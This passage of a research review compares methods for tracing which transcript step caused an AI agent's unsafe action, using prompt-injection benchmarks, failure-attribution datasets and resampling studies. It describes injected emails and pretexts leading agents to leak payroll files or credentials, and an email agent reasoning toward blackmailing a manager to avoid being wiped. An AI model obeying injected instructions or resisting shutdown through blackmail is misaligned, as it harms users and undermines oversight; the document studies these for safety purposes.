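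| Source of unsafe runs | Runs | Mean length in steps | Longest | Median distance from cause to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 231 | 9.2 | 18 | 2 |
| Agent3Sigma Stage | 187 | 21.7 | 92 | 1 |
| Agent3Sigma Canary | 114 | 13.3 | 44 | 3 |

A distance of 1 means the cause comes immediately before the action. The longest run in the collection, with 97 steps, ended in a refusal.

A language model helped write the labels. A program then checked that each cause came before its action, another round of model review compared the labels with the definitions, and labels that failed were sent back for repair. The paper also mentions human review but gives no figures for it. Any score measured against these labels is less meaningful if the labels are unreliable.

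Some unsafe runs also have labels for intermediate steps, which Chen and colleagues divide into two kinds. An attack chain traces how the attacker's influence spreads, and an execution chain contains the later steps through which the agent carries out the harm. In one of their examples, a user builds up a pretext over several messages (the attack chain), then gives the instruction annotated as the cause, and the agent uses its tools to reach a set of credentials (the execution chain).

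They tested incremental attribution and leave-one-out. For leave-one-out, they averaged the log-likelihood over the action's tokens. This doesn't affect the ranking within a run, because every step's score is divided by the same number of tokens.

### The step just before the action

The next table gives Hit@1, the share of unsafe runs in which the method ranked the labelled cause first. The evaluation covers 531 of the 532 runs. The last column is for a rule that always names the step just before the unsafe action. Its values can be worked out from the distances that Chen and colleagues report.

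| Unsafe runs | Incremental attribution | Leave-one-out | Always the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (531) | 34.1% | 54.1% | 35.6% |
| Cause is the previous step (189) | 41.3% | 85.2% | 100% |
| Cause is further back (342) | 30.1% | 36.8% | 0% |

Incremental attribution found 181 causes, including 103 that were further back in the transcript, which the simple rule can never find. But the rule would have found 189 causes in total, so an investigator choosing a single suspect would have been right slightly more often by following the rule, without any attribution method.

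Leave-one-out did much better, identifying 287 causes, but 161 of these were the step just before the action. When the cause was further back, it ranked the wrong step first in almost two thirds of runs. Chen and colleagues don't report which steps the methods chose when they were wrong. If leave-one-out often chose the step just before the action in those runs too, part of its success on nearby causes would come from a bias towards late steps rather than from detecting the cause.

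A stronger control would select the latest text from outside the agent, such as a tool result or a user's message. In AgentDojo the malicious instructions always arrive in tool results, so this rule might find many causes that the simple rule misses. A method that can't outperform it would be of little use to an investigator who already suspects an injection.

The results also differ between the sources:

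| Source of unsafe runs | Incremental attribution | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 35.1% | 60.2% |
| Agent3Sigma Stage | 31.2% | 59.7% |
| Agent3Sigma Canary | 36.8% | 32.5% |

Leave-one-out loses its advantage on Canary, where the agents work with real tools and files. The difference there, 42 causes against 37, could be chance, but leave-one-out's fall from about 60% is too large to dismiss. Causes in Canary also tend to be further from the action, where leave-one-out generally does badly. Real incidents may be more like Canary than like the other two sources, so the overall figure of 54% is probably too high for them.

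Incremental attribution did even worse on refusals, correctly identifying the cause in only 15.4% of them, compared with 69.7% for leave-one-out. The cause was the previous step in 205 of the 409 refusals in the evaluation, so the simple rule of always choosing the previous step would be right 50.1% of the time.

Many of these errors were near misses. Chen and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a run 1 point if the cause ranks first, a half if it ranks second, a third if it ranks third, and so on. For refusals whose cause was the previous step, incremental attribution averaged 0.554 points despite ranking only 18% of the causes first. To average that much, it must have ranked the cause second in at least seven out of ten misses. An investigator who reads the top three steps would therefore miss far fewer causes than these Hit@1 figures suggest, although in a run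 of eight steps, three steps are already a large part of the transcript.

### Later steps take the credit

The chain labels help explain why leave-one-out misses distant causes. The next table shows the share of labelled chain steps that each method ranked in its top three, averaged over all unsafe runs with a labelled chain.

| Chain | Incremental attribution | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack chain (127 runs) | 37% | 23% |
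| Execution chain (214 runs) | 42% | 77% |

Leave-one-out is good at finding the steps where an agent carries out the harm but poor at finding the steps where an attacker prepares it. One would expect this if later steps repeat the content of earlier ones. In the payroll case, the plan would rank above the email that prompted it, and the benchmark would count this as an error because the email would be the labeled step.

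The low Hit@1 shows that investigators can't rely on direct effects to find the source. Leave-one-out may still have measured those effects well, since the plan could have a larger direct effect than the source.

Long runs are also harder because they contain more candidate steps, and both explanations probably apply. An experimenter could separate them by adding harmless steps between the cause and the action. If accuracy fell only when the added steps repeated the attacker's request, repetition would be the reason.

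Incremental attribution placed 42% of AgentDojo's execution steps in its top three, which is about what random picks would achieve in a run of median length. The median AgentDojo run has eight steps, so at most seven can come before the action, and three random picks would cover at least 43% of them. Incremental attribution placed none of the attack-chain steps in its top three, but only 30 AgentDojo runs have such a chain.

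### Ordinary actions reverse the order

In the 409 runs where the agent did what the user wanted, incremental attribution found the labelled cause 62.1% of the time and leave-one-out 37.2%. Both methods were right in all 117 runs where the action came directly after the user's request and the only other candidate was the system's standing instructions. In the other 292, incremental attribution was right 46.9% of the time and leave-one-out 12.0%.

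An ordinary action is typically caused by the user's request, which comes near the start. Incremental attribution scores the request when it first appears, before the agent has repeated any of it. Leave-one-out removes the request later, when the agent has often searched for the right file, read it and written down what it intends to do, so the task is still clear from the rest of the record. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the chain results and the arithmetic of redundant steps.

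This makes it harder to recommend leave-one-out for all unsafe actions. Most attacks in these test sets enter partway through the run, but an agent can also do harm while pursuing the task it was given. According to Axios, OpenAI explained its agents' attack on Hugging Face this way. In such a run, as with ordinary actions, the cause may be in the opening request and many steps may repeat the goal. Leave-one-out would then probably do worse than on injected instructions.

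An investigator could run both methods and look for disagreements. If incremental attribution ranks an early request first and leave-one-out ranks a late plan first, the request may have led to the unsafe action by influencing the plan. But the logarithmic scale could also cause this disagreement, so the investigator would still have to rerun the agent without the request to find out.

### Whose likelihoods are they?

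A score can show what influenced an agent only if the model that computes it responds to the transcript much as the agent did. Qian and colleagues met this condition by using the agent's own model to compute the scores. Chen and colleagues don't name the model that computed their likelihoods, so readers can't tell whether the scores reflect how the agents responded to the transcripts or how another model did.

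Changing the scoring model can change the answer. *AgentDoG* (2026) applied Qian and colleagues' method with a small guard model trained to recognise unsafe agent behavior. In one case, a user asked an agent to send money to a contact named Zhang Wei. The agent found three people with that name, assumed the user meant a coworker, and paid him. The guard model gave the step with this assumption a score of +0.40. The guard's base model gave the same step −0.26 and ranked the payment system's confirmation above it.

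*AgentDoG* presents this as evidence that safety training improves attribution, but the example doesn't clearly show that. The method scores only steps that come before the target action, and the payment system's confirmation has a score, so the target must have been the agent's closing message that it had sent the money. The confirmation is a good reason to write that message. To explain the payment, the investigator would have to make the payment itself the target.

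A smaller model can still help find injected instructions. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses leave-one-out as a defence while the agent is running. Before the agent does something risky, such as sending a message, a second model measures how much the user's request and each tool result contribute to the likelihood of that action. If a tool result contributes more than the request, another model removes any instructions from that result, and the agent decides again.

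When Gemini 3 Pro was the agent, scoring models with more than 8 billion parameters identified most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion gave near-perfect protection. In a harder test, where attackers could read the conversation and adapt to it, the defence cut the attack success rate from 89% to 4%. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 71%.

These figures measure how well the defence protects the agent, not how well it identifies the cause of an unsafe action. The defence succeeds if it cleans the malicious text, even if it also cleans three harmless tool results, but an investigator still needs to know which of the four caused the action. Kim and colleagues also compare only the user's request with text from outside. They leave out the agent's own messages, including the later plans and tool calls that probably receive much of the attribution in Chen and colleagues'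 test. Investigators who want only the outside source could do the same, but they would miss any cause in the agent's own reasoning.

The defence provides a rare test of how much influence survives in that reasoning, because after cleaning a tool result, it also hides the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading that result. On average, 0.29% of attacks succeeded with this extra measure and 1.75% without it. So some agents did return to the attacker's goal because their earlier reasoning still contained it, as the payroll agent would. But cleaning the source alone stopped nearly all attacks, which suggests that a plan as influential as the payroll agent's may be uncommon in these tests. The agents may also have written little reasoning before they acted, and longer runs would give a plan more time to affect what the agent does.

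Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* that leave-one-out beat incremental attribution at identifying the source, and that a scoring model could match the labels well without reproducing the agent's actions. The second finding helps anyone investigating a closed model. It also weakens the case that such scores are faithful, because a model that would have acted differently can apparently find the labelled step just as well. It may be recognising which text looks relevant to the action, as a human reader would.

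### Learned masks remain untested

Chen and colleagues used leave-one-out and incremental attribution, the simplest ways to mask a transcript, as baselines rather than as the best available methods. A limited search found no study that has run a learned mask like Dynamask's on agent transcripts, so the results so far don't show how well one would work.

Masking would probably help with repeated instructions. Leave-one-out gives two redundant emails a score of zero each, but a mask chosen by searching for the most damaging set of deletions could remove both.

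A learned mask would be less likely to find a source whose influence passes through a plan. In the payroll case, the agent usually sends the file if it has the plan without the email, but almost never if it has the email without the plan. A mask optimized to preserve the action with as few steps as possible would therefore keep the plan and drop the email, and one optimized to prevent the action with a single deletion would delete the plan. Both would select the plan as the cause, as leave-one-out does.

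Many of the labelled runs are short enough to test without learning a mask. With seven steps before the action, a program can try all 128 combinations and find the best set directly. A median Stage run has 20 steps. If 19 of them come before the action, there are 524,288 combinations, and a learned mask would start to save a lot of work. But even these runs are weak evidence about incidents that take hundreds of steps to develop. In about nine out of ten of the unsafe runs, the labelled cause was no more than seven steps before the action.

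## How far the labelled answers can be trusted

Leave-one-out matched the labelled cause in 54% of the unsafe runs, but a language model had helped to write those labels. Every accuracy figure for step attribution depends on someone's judgement of which step was decisive. Most researchers ask experts to read failed runs, but some insert an error into a successful run or correct a step in a failed one and run the agent again. An inserted error comes with some evidence that it changed the outcome, rather than only an expert's judgement that it did. However, inserted errors can be so conspicuous that a simple program finds them without following the run.

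### Experts reading failed runs

The Who&When dataset from 2025 contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work on a task together. A program assembled 126 of these systems, which contributed one run each. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand. Human experts read the runs and, over several rounds, agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The labels therefore depend on the experts' judgement of whether a correction would have rescued the run.

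Language models, which researchers call judges in this role, then tried to name the same steps. The best early result was 14.2%, about what random choice would achieve.

Later papers report much better results on the same data. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called CHIEF. A language model divides the run into subtasks, writes down what success in each would look like, and works backwards from the failed subtasks to an agent and then to a step. It doesn't blame a step if a later one repaired the damage. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint, or from a substitute complaint based on the failed result. It links the complaint to earlier steps and asks a model which imagined repairs would resolve it. Both papers describe their methods as counterfactual, but both methods rely on a model's opinion about what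 would have happened instead of rerunning the agent.

Two other methods appeared in late 2026. *RECAST*, by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), trains a small network on the internal states of a language model as it reads labelled runs. *CoLFA*, by Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), selects related steps and presents them to a judge in compact form. The table shows how often each method identified the labelled step. The automatically built systems produced short runs (8.7 steps on average), and the hand-built system produced long ones (51.6 steps).

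| Method | Automatically built systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| CHIEF, as first reported | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF, rerun by Jin and colleagues | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| CHIEF, rerun by Luo and colleagues | 36.5–41.3% | 10.3–13.8% |
| SIRCA | 44.4% | 24.1% |
| RECAST | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| CoLFA | 52.4–54.8% | 27.6–32.8% |

The ranges cover different judge models, and SIRCA's figure for the hand-built system is derived from the gains that Jiang and colleagues report. CHIEF's results show that a single paper's score isn't very reliable. In its own paper, CHIEF found 17 of the 58 labelled steps in the long runs, but it found only six or eight when Luo and colleagues reran it with other models. Its score on the short runs also fell from 52.0% to 45.6% when Wang and colleagues withheld the correct answer to the task.

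FAMAS, a 2025 method that repeats the task many times and compares the runs statistically, has the highest score on the long runs, at 41.4%. Wang and colleagues calculate that it uses about eight times as many tokens as CHIEF.

Some of the progress comes from better models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models by prompting them directly. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the labelled step in 52.4% of the short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of the long ones. These percentages match samples of 63 and 28 runs, so the second figure is probably 11 out of 28. With so few runs, Opus's true rate on long runs could be between about 24% and 58%.

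Accuracy is lower on longer transcripts. Luo and colleagues also tested CoLFA on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. It identified the exact step in at most 23.6% of them, and its answers were about 35 steps off on average. It came within five steps in 36.2% of the runs, so an investigator who read only the five steps on either side of its answer would usually miss the labelled step.

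### Records that leave out what the agent read

Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. Chen and colleagues, who built TraceElephant, judge that in at least 21% of its cases a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. In the payroll case, the outputs might show the agent's plan to send the file but not the email it had read.

TraceElephant contains complete records of 220 failures from two multi-agent systems and a single coding agent. Each record includes the instructions, the messages the agents received, the tool logs and the design of the system. A judge that could search these records named the labelled step in 30% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 19% without the inputs and to 17% without the system design as well.

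Chen and colleagues also let the judge rerun the system from the steps it suspected. This raised the judge's accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more cases out of 220. The gain may be small because the judge chose poor experiments, or because the experiments led it to good answers that were scored as mistakes when they differed from the experts' labels.

### When experts give different answers

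An expert's label may be only one of several reasonable answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection. Three experts, hired after technical interviews and trial tasks, independently labelled every step of 289 failed runs. In up to about 60% of cases, they disagreed about which steps had caused the failure. In one example, an analyst expects the agents to begin by searching the web and blames the step where they start writing code. Another analyst thinks writing code first is sensible and blames a later step.

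Therefore, In and colleagues keep all the labels and rank each step by the share of experts who marked it. They also find that models that answer several times match the experts well, and conclude that flawed benchmarks are largely to blame for the poor results on Who&When. That conclusion is too strong, because more answers give a model more chances to match an expert, and an investigator learns less from ten candidate steps than from one.

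Disagreement alone can't explain the low scores either. Suppose 60% of runs have three equally good answers and the label is one of them at random. A perfect judge would still match the label in 40% + 60% × ⅓ = 60% of runs. The best scores on the long Who&When runs are well below 60%.

A stricter definition of a cause would remove part of the disagreement. In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no guidance on what to count as one, and let them mark as many steps as they liked. The TraceElephant annotators had to name the one step at which failure became inevitable. Before any discussion, their agreement on the step was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on the responsible agent was slightly higher, at 0.72.

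Researchers can define the step that caused a failure in different ways. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. TraceElephant labels the checker's step as the cause, because the run could still have been saved until then. Under the Who&When definition, the cause is the step where the fact was invented, because it is the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run. A judge trained on one dataset would therefore lose points on the other for applying the definition it learned.

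A definition also can't settle what the agent should have done instead. The two analysts in the web-search example disagreed about this. It's probably easier to recognise a mistake than to decide which of several mistakes ruined the run. *CatchBench* (2026) cites a study in which annotators classified 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect and agreed 89.1% of the time. That figure includes agreement by chance, so it isn't directly comparable with TraceElephant's 0.64.

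### Inserting an error into a run that worked

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this problem by creating the failures. Its pipeline takes a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step, and adds an instruction that causes the agent to make an error there. The agent then continues without the instruction. If the run then fails, the pipeline adds it to the dataset and labels the inserted error as the decisive step. The dataset has 12,326 such failures, based on 26 existing benchmarks that cover text, images and video.

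Unlike expert labels, each of these labels is backed by a run that had the same beginning and succeeded without the error. But an agent's behaviour varies randomly between runs, so a failure after the insertion doesn't prove that the error caused it. Suppose the agent fails in 30 of 100 runs from the chosen point even without an inserted error. If the makers insert 50 fatal errors and 50 harmless ones, they will see about 65 failures, and in about 15 of those the labelled error didn't cause the failure. Restarting the agent several times from the same point without the error would show how often it fails anyway.

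Current models do far better on these runs than on the natural failures in Who&When, but only when they evaluate the steps one after another. Jin and colleagues tested three models on 1,251 text runs. GPT-5.6 Luna identified the inserted error 63.6% of the time when it evaluated the steps this way, but only 33.3% of the time when given the whole run at once. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 62.2% and 26.0%, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 60.3% and 21.1%. Random choice scored 25.7%, so DeepSeek and Qwen did no better than chance when given the whole run.

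The design of the dataset may explain why judging step by step works so well. Each run was on course to succeed until a mistake was inserted, so a judge that stops at the first serious mistake will usually be right. Natural failures often contain harmless mistakes before the one that caused the failure. On the long Who&When runs, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 19% when it judged step by step and 18% when it read the whole transcript at once.

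Judges make other systematic errors. *Verifying the Verifiers*, a study of failed software tasks, found that weaker judges too often blamed a defect in the task when the agent was at fault. The same bias could lead a judge to blame a confusing tool or instruction for an agent's unsafe decision.

*AgenTracer*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, combines inserted errors with the reverse experiment, in which a program corrects a step in a failed run and replays the rest. Natural errors are therefore also labelled by experiment. But a correction can give the agent information it never had. If the correction contains the answer to the task, it could make the run succeed at almost any step, even a harmless one.

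An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting dataset identified 42.9% of the labelled steps in the short Who&When runs and 20.7% in the long ones when given the task's correct answer. Its feedback also improved the performance of other multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. This shows that its diagnoses are useful for repair, whether or not they match an expert's label. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests this directly by crediting a diagnosis if acting on it makes the failed run succeed, but notes that the step where a fix works need not be the earliest cause.

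### Clues that give the inserted error away

An inserted error may be easier to find than a natural one because the agent was instructed to make it, and that instruction may noticeably change how the agent writes. When an agent misreads a date by accident, the mistaken step looks like its other steps.

Xu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and gave it one step at a time, so it couldn't compare a step with the rest of the run. In one test case, ALFAgent, an agent that plays text-based games, announces that a book is ready to be put away, although an earlier step records that the book wasn't there. Recognising this error should require both steps, but the classifier found the inserted error in all 311 ALFAgent runs, relying mostly on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". GPT-4.1, which was given the full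 runs, found 59%. In 3,276 runs of another system, the classifier found 95% of the errors using only the agent's reasoning.

ALFAgent has an even simpler clue to where the error is. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the error, because the resumed steps contain none. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the reasoning contains. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. The scores of models without this training fell by at most nine points.

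RECAST may also rely on the same clues, though nobody has tested this yet. After training on other runs from *Who&When Pro*, it finds 91.4% of the inserted errors in that dataset, but it finds only 45.4% and 33.3% of the labelled steps in the two parts of Who&When. Natural failures are probably harder to trace anyway, which could explain some of the difference.

AFTraj, a dataset that contains both kinds of failure, allows a more direct comparison:

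| Reader | Inserted errors (108 runs) | Natural failures (55 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one step at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The classifier and GPT-4.1 have the same overall accuracy, 50.3%, but only because of how many failures of each kind are in the dataset. Comparing inserted errors with natural ones across the whole dataset isn't quite fair, because every coding failure has an inserted error while most failures in tool-using tasks are natural. Xu and Gao therefore also examined 468 failures from tool-using tasks alone. There, a classifier that used the words of each step was more accurate on inserted errors than one that used only the step's position, length and format (64% against 45%), but not on natural ones (58% against 63%).

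Expert labels can reflect the experts' habits as well as the right answer. Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal states of small language models as they processed the Who&When runs. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found 47.6% of the labelled steps in the short runs, while the best way of prompting the same model found 14.3%. They conclude that the model's internal states contain the answer but its output doesn't give it. But the classifier was trained on the experts' labels, so it may have learned what kind of step experts tend to mark.

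### Failures with no decisive step

Some natural failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Each task has a known list of correct actions, so a program can check after every change to the database whether those actions would still produce the right result. The decisive step is the first change after which they would not.

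Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a decisive step that the program could confirm. In the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible. By convention, the label for those runs marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. Always choosing the last step is therefore right in 67% to 96% of runs, depending on the set, but does little better than chance on the failures with a confirmed decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind, and find that several published methods still have a clear advantage on other datasets.

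This matters less for unsafe actions, because the agent has acted rather than given up. But the database test, like the strict point-of-no-return definition, would usually identify only the harmful act itself.

### From failed tasks to harm

Most of these datasets cover failed tasks. Their labels record why an agent gave a wrong answer or left a bug in the code, and a program can usually check whether a correction worked. An unsafe run may pass that kind of check. For example, the payroll agent could write a perfect summary of the supplier emails and still send the file to a stranger.

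ATBench and HINTBench label risk instead. ATBench, from the developers of the AgentDoG guard model, classifies unsafe runs by where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. HINTBench covers long runs that become dangerous without an attacker, and a judge has to find the risky steps in them. Both are closer to incident investigation than a set of failed web searches is. But a step can be risky without having caused the harm. If the payroll agent had also opened a suspicious attachment that did nothing, an annotator could rightly mark that step as risky, even though removing it wouldn't have kept the file safe.

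### Labels that could test faithfulness

Expert labels can only test whether a method picks the same steps as the experts who read the transcript. That test is useful if the aim is to save an investigator reading time. Better instructions and more annotators would make the labels more consistent, but they would not show which steps caused the unsafe action.

An inserted error can test faithfulness if control runs show that it changed the outcome and if its wording doesn't give it away. Even then, the agent wrote all the later steps after the error was inserted, so the label reflects the error's total effect and can't be used to test a measure of direct effects, such as leave-one-out.

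A more convincing test would score the same text in runs where it affects the agent's action and runs where it doesn't. Suppose the payroll agent sends the file in 40 of 100 runs with the malicious email and in 2 of 100 without it. In a second set of runs, the agent also has the stored memory of monthly payroll deliveries from the earlier example, and it sends the file in 95 of 100 runs with or without the email. The email reads the same in both sets, so an expert could easily blame it in both. A method that measures the email's total effect should give it a high score in the first set and a score near zero in the second.

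## Resampling a model's reasoning before a harmful decision

An agent may write several pages of reasoning between reading the malicious email and sending the payroll file. An investigator can test one sentence of that reasoning by repeatedly restarting the model just before it, letting the model continue, and counting how often it still sends the file. This method, called resampling, measures the sentence's total effect, because everything after the sentence can change too. It also doesn't require anyone to invent replacement text.

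### Three measures that only partly agree

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed a sentence-by-sentence version of resampling on maths problems in *Thought Anchors*. They chose ten problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

Their first measure was resampling, with 100 rollouts (fresh continuations) from each sentence. The second was attention, which is how a model weighs earlier text as it writes. Some parts of the model concentrate their attention on a few sentences, and those sentences score highly. The third was how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed when they blocked all attention to one sentence. This is close to masking, since it hides a sentence and leaves the later ones as recorded.

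The measures agreed weakly. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the blocking scores correlated with the resampling scores at 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Attention and resampling correlated at 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues consider this encouraging, because blocking measures direct effects, resampling measures total effects, and the resampling scores are noisy. But the blocking scores alone would tell an investigator little about the total effects.

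Incremental attribution scores the target action as if it came next, so it can miss a step that starts a long piece of work. Asking a model for its answer partway through a solution has the same weakness. In one solution, the model had to find how many binary digits a certain number has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal first. Resampling showed a large rise in accuracy at that sentence. Asking for the answer immediately afterward showed no rise, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

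### An email agent that may resort to blackmail

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a harmful decision. It adapted a scenario from Anthropic in which an AI called Alex handles a company's email. At 4:53 p.m., Alex has learned that a manager named Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m., that only Kyle can stop this, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model reasons in a private scratchpad and then writes its emails.

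The researchers used four open reasoning models, collected 20 transcripts from each that ended in blackmail, and ran 100 rollouts from every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted each rollout into one of six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by function, such as assessing the situation, stating a wish to survive, identifying leverage or making a plan.

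A sentence's importance is the distance between two sets of outcomes:

importance(S) = KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log[P(a) / Q(a)]

Q(a) is the share of rollouts that end in outcome a when the model continues from the original sentence S. P(a) is the share when the model writes a new sentence in place of S, counting only rollouts where the new sentence differs in meaning from S. To check this, a program converts the sentences into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Two sentences count as different if they are less similar than the median pair.

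The filter matters because a model often rewrites the same sentence in other words. Suppose the payroll agent sends the file in 93 of 100 rollouts that keep its plan. Another 100 rollouts restart just before the plan. In 40 of them the agent writes much the same plan, and it sends the file in 37 of those. In the other 60 it writes something else and sends the file in 3. Without the filter, all 100 restarted rollouts count, so the comparison is between 40% and 93% and the importance is 0.95. The filter removes the 40 with a similar plan, which changes the comparison to 5% against 93% and raises the importance to 2.33.

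Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) point out three drawbacks of this formula in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. Its score has no sign, so a sentence that makes blackmail less likely can score as highly as one that makes it more likely. It also counts shifts between outcomes that the investigator may not care about, such as from a veiled threat to an explicit one. And if the model nearly always writes the same sentence, the filter leaves very few rollouts to compare. Du and colleagues prefer the plain change in the probability of one chosen outcome.

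### Ideas that come back

Replacing a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its idea. If resampling replaces the sentence that points out the affair, the model may point it out three sentences later and still threaten Kyle. The original sentence then scores near zero even if the idea was essential.

Macar and colleagues therefore measure resilience, the number of times they have to intervene before an idea stops reappearing. They resample from the sentence and search the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they add one to the count and resample from the matching sentence. They stop when no sentence is close enough.

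They then calculate a stricter importance score with the same formula, but among the rollouts without the sentence, they count only those in which nothing similar appears later. In an invented example, the model blackmails Kyle in 90 of 100 rollouts that keep the sentence about the affair. In 100 rollouts without it, the model expresses a similar idea later in 80 and blackmails Kyle in 72 of those. In the other 20, it never expresses the idea and blackmails him in 2. The simple score compares 90% with 74% (74 of 100), and the strict score compares 90% with 10% (2 of 20).

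The simple score was about the same for every category of sentence, so it couldn't show what drove the blackmail. On the strict score, planning sentences had more influence than the rest, while sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the chance of blackmail is 50%, those scores correspond to a change of two to four percentage points, and chance alone would usually make two batches of 100 rollouts from the same point differ by more. Self-preservation sentences were also the least resilient, disappearing after about one to four interventions.

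The high score for plans is less informative than it looks, because the strict score selects rollouts by what the model wrote later. A rollout that never mentions threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat to Kyle, regardless of why the model took another course. The same selection makes the low score for self-preservation more convincing. Rollouts that never mention survival ended in blackmail about as often, even though one would expect them to do so less.

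However, this result covers only the sentences the model writes. The threat of being wiped stays in the emails whatever the model writes, and a model could act on it without ever stating a wish to survive. Macar and colleagues similarly caution that what a model writes may not match what happens inside it. To test the effect of the threat itself, an experimenter would have to remove it from the emails and rerun the model.

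The evidence also comes from one scenario and from transcripts chosen because they ended in blackmail. The model reads everything at the start, reasons once and acts, so no tool result arrives partway through that could change its decision. A small model judged every outcome, and any systematic error it made, such as reading a firm appeal as a veiled threat, would affect all the scores.

### Sentences the model would have written itself

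Researchers have often tested a model's reasoning by inserting sentences they wrote themselves. Macar and colleagues call a sentence on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They compared the two by inserting sentences that might deter blackmail, such as ones expressing doubt or an ethical concern.

The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model write many candidates at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. The on-policy sentences changed the blackmail rate far more and sometimes eliminated blackmail, while the effects of the off-policy sentences clustered near zero. Randomly chosen insertion points gave a similar pattern.

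They also examined the text immediately around each insertion. The table shows how often the model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan. The second scenario concerns whistleblowing, and the third task consists of maths problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail (ignored / acknowledged / changed plan) | Whistleblowing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
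| Another model | 26.1 / 9.7 / 64.2% | 25.7 / 3.8 / 70.5% | 24.2 / 25.9 / 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5 / 10.7 / 64.7% | 14.0 / 7.5 / 78.5% | 9.2 / 26.2 / 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 / 10.3 / 62.0% | 17.8 / 4.5 / 77.8% | 22.5 / 28.9 / 48.6% |
| On-policy | 11.4 / 21.1 / 67.4% | 7.1 / 5.5 / 87.4% | 32.3 / 12.6 / 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as off-policy ones, but it changed its plan only slightly more often in response to them. Off-policy sentences changed the plan more than 60% of the time but had almost no effect on the final outcome. This may be partly because a new plan can be just as harmful. In one case, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the model to consider exposing Kyle's behaviour to get him removed.

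Macar and colleagues gave another reason in slides for a 2026 conference. They said that text foreign to the model triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it. But on maths problems, the model ignored on-policy sentences most often and handwritten ones least often, so the advantage of on-policy text may depend on the task. On-policy sentences also tend to fit their context better. For example, "However, that's speculative" is a more specific response to an idea than "But I'm not sure". Part of the difference could therefore come from the sentences' content.

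### What this means for masking

Masking also gives a model text it wouldn't have written, such as the payroll plan without the email that prompted it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removing steps for this reason and relies mainly on resampling. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* prefers removal, partly because it is simple to apply to many steps at once.

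The comparison in *Thought Branches* doesn't settle this, because it tested inserting steps, whereas masking deletes them. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four models that someone had changed one step of their reasoning and asked which one. The models located an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but a deleted step only a few percent of the time. If error correction depends on noticing something odd, deletions should trigger less of it. However, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that models often drift back to their usual answer after an edit without reporting that anything was wrong.

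Masking also gives the model no chance to correct anything, because the investigator measures the likelihood of the target action immediately. Macar and colleagues instead let the model keep writing after each insertion. The lack of a chance to correct may explain why foreign text had such a strong influence in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, where the model had to choose an action right after reading reasoning from a different decision. In the mismatched pairs cut late in the reasoning, its top choice followed the foreign reasoning 68.9% of the time. That experiment also transplanted whole passages, which are harder to ignore than one sentence.

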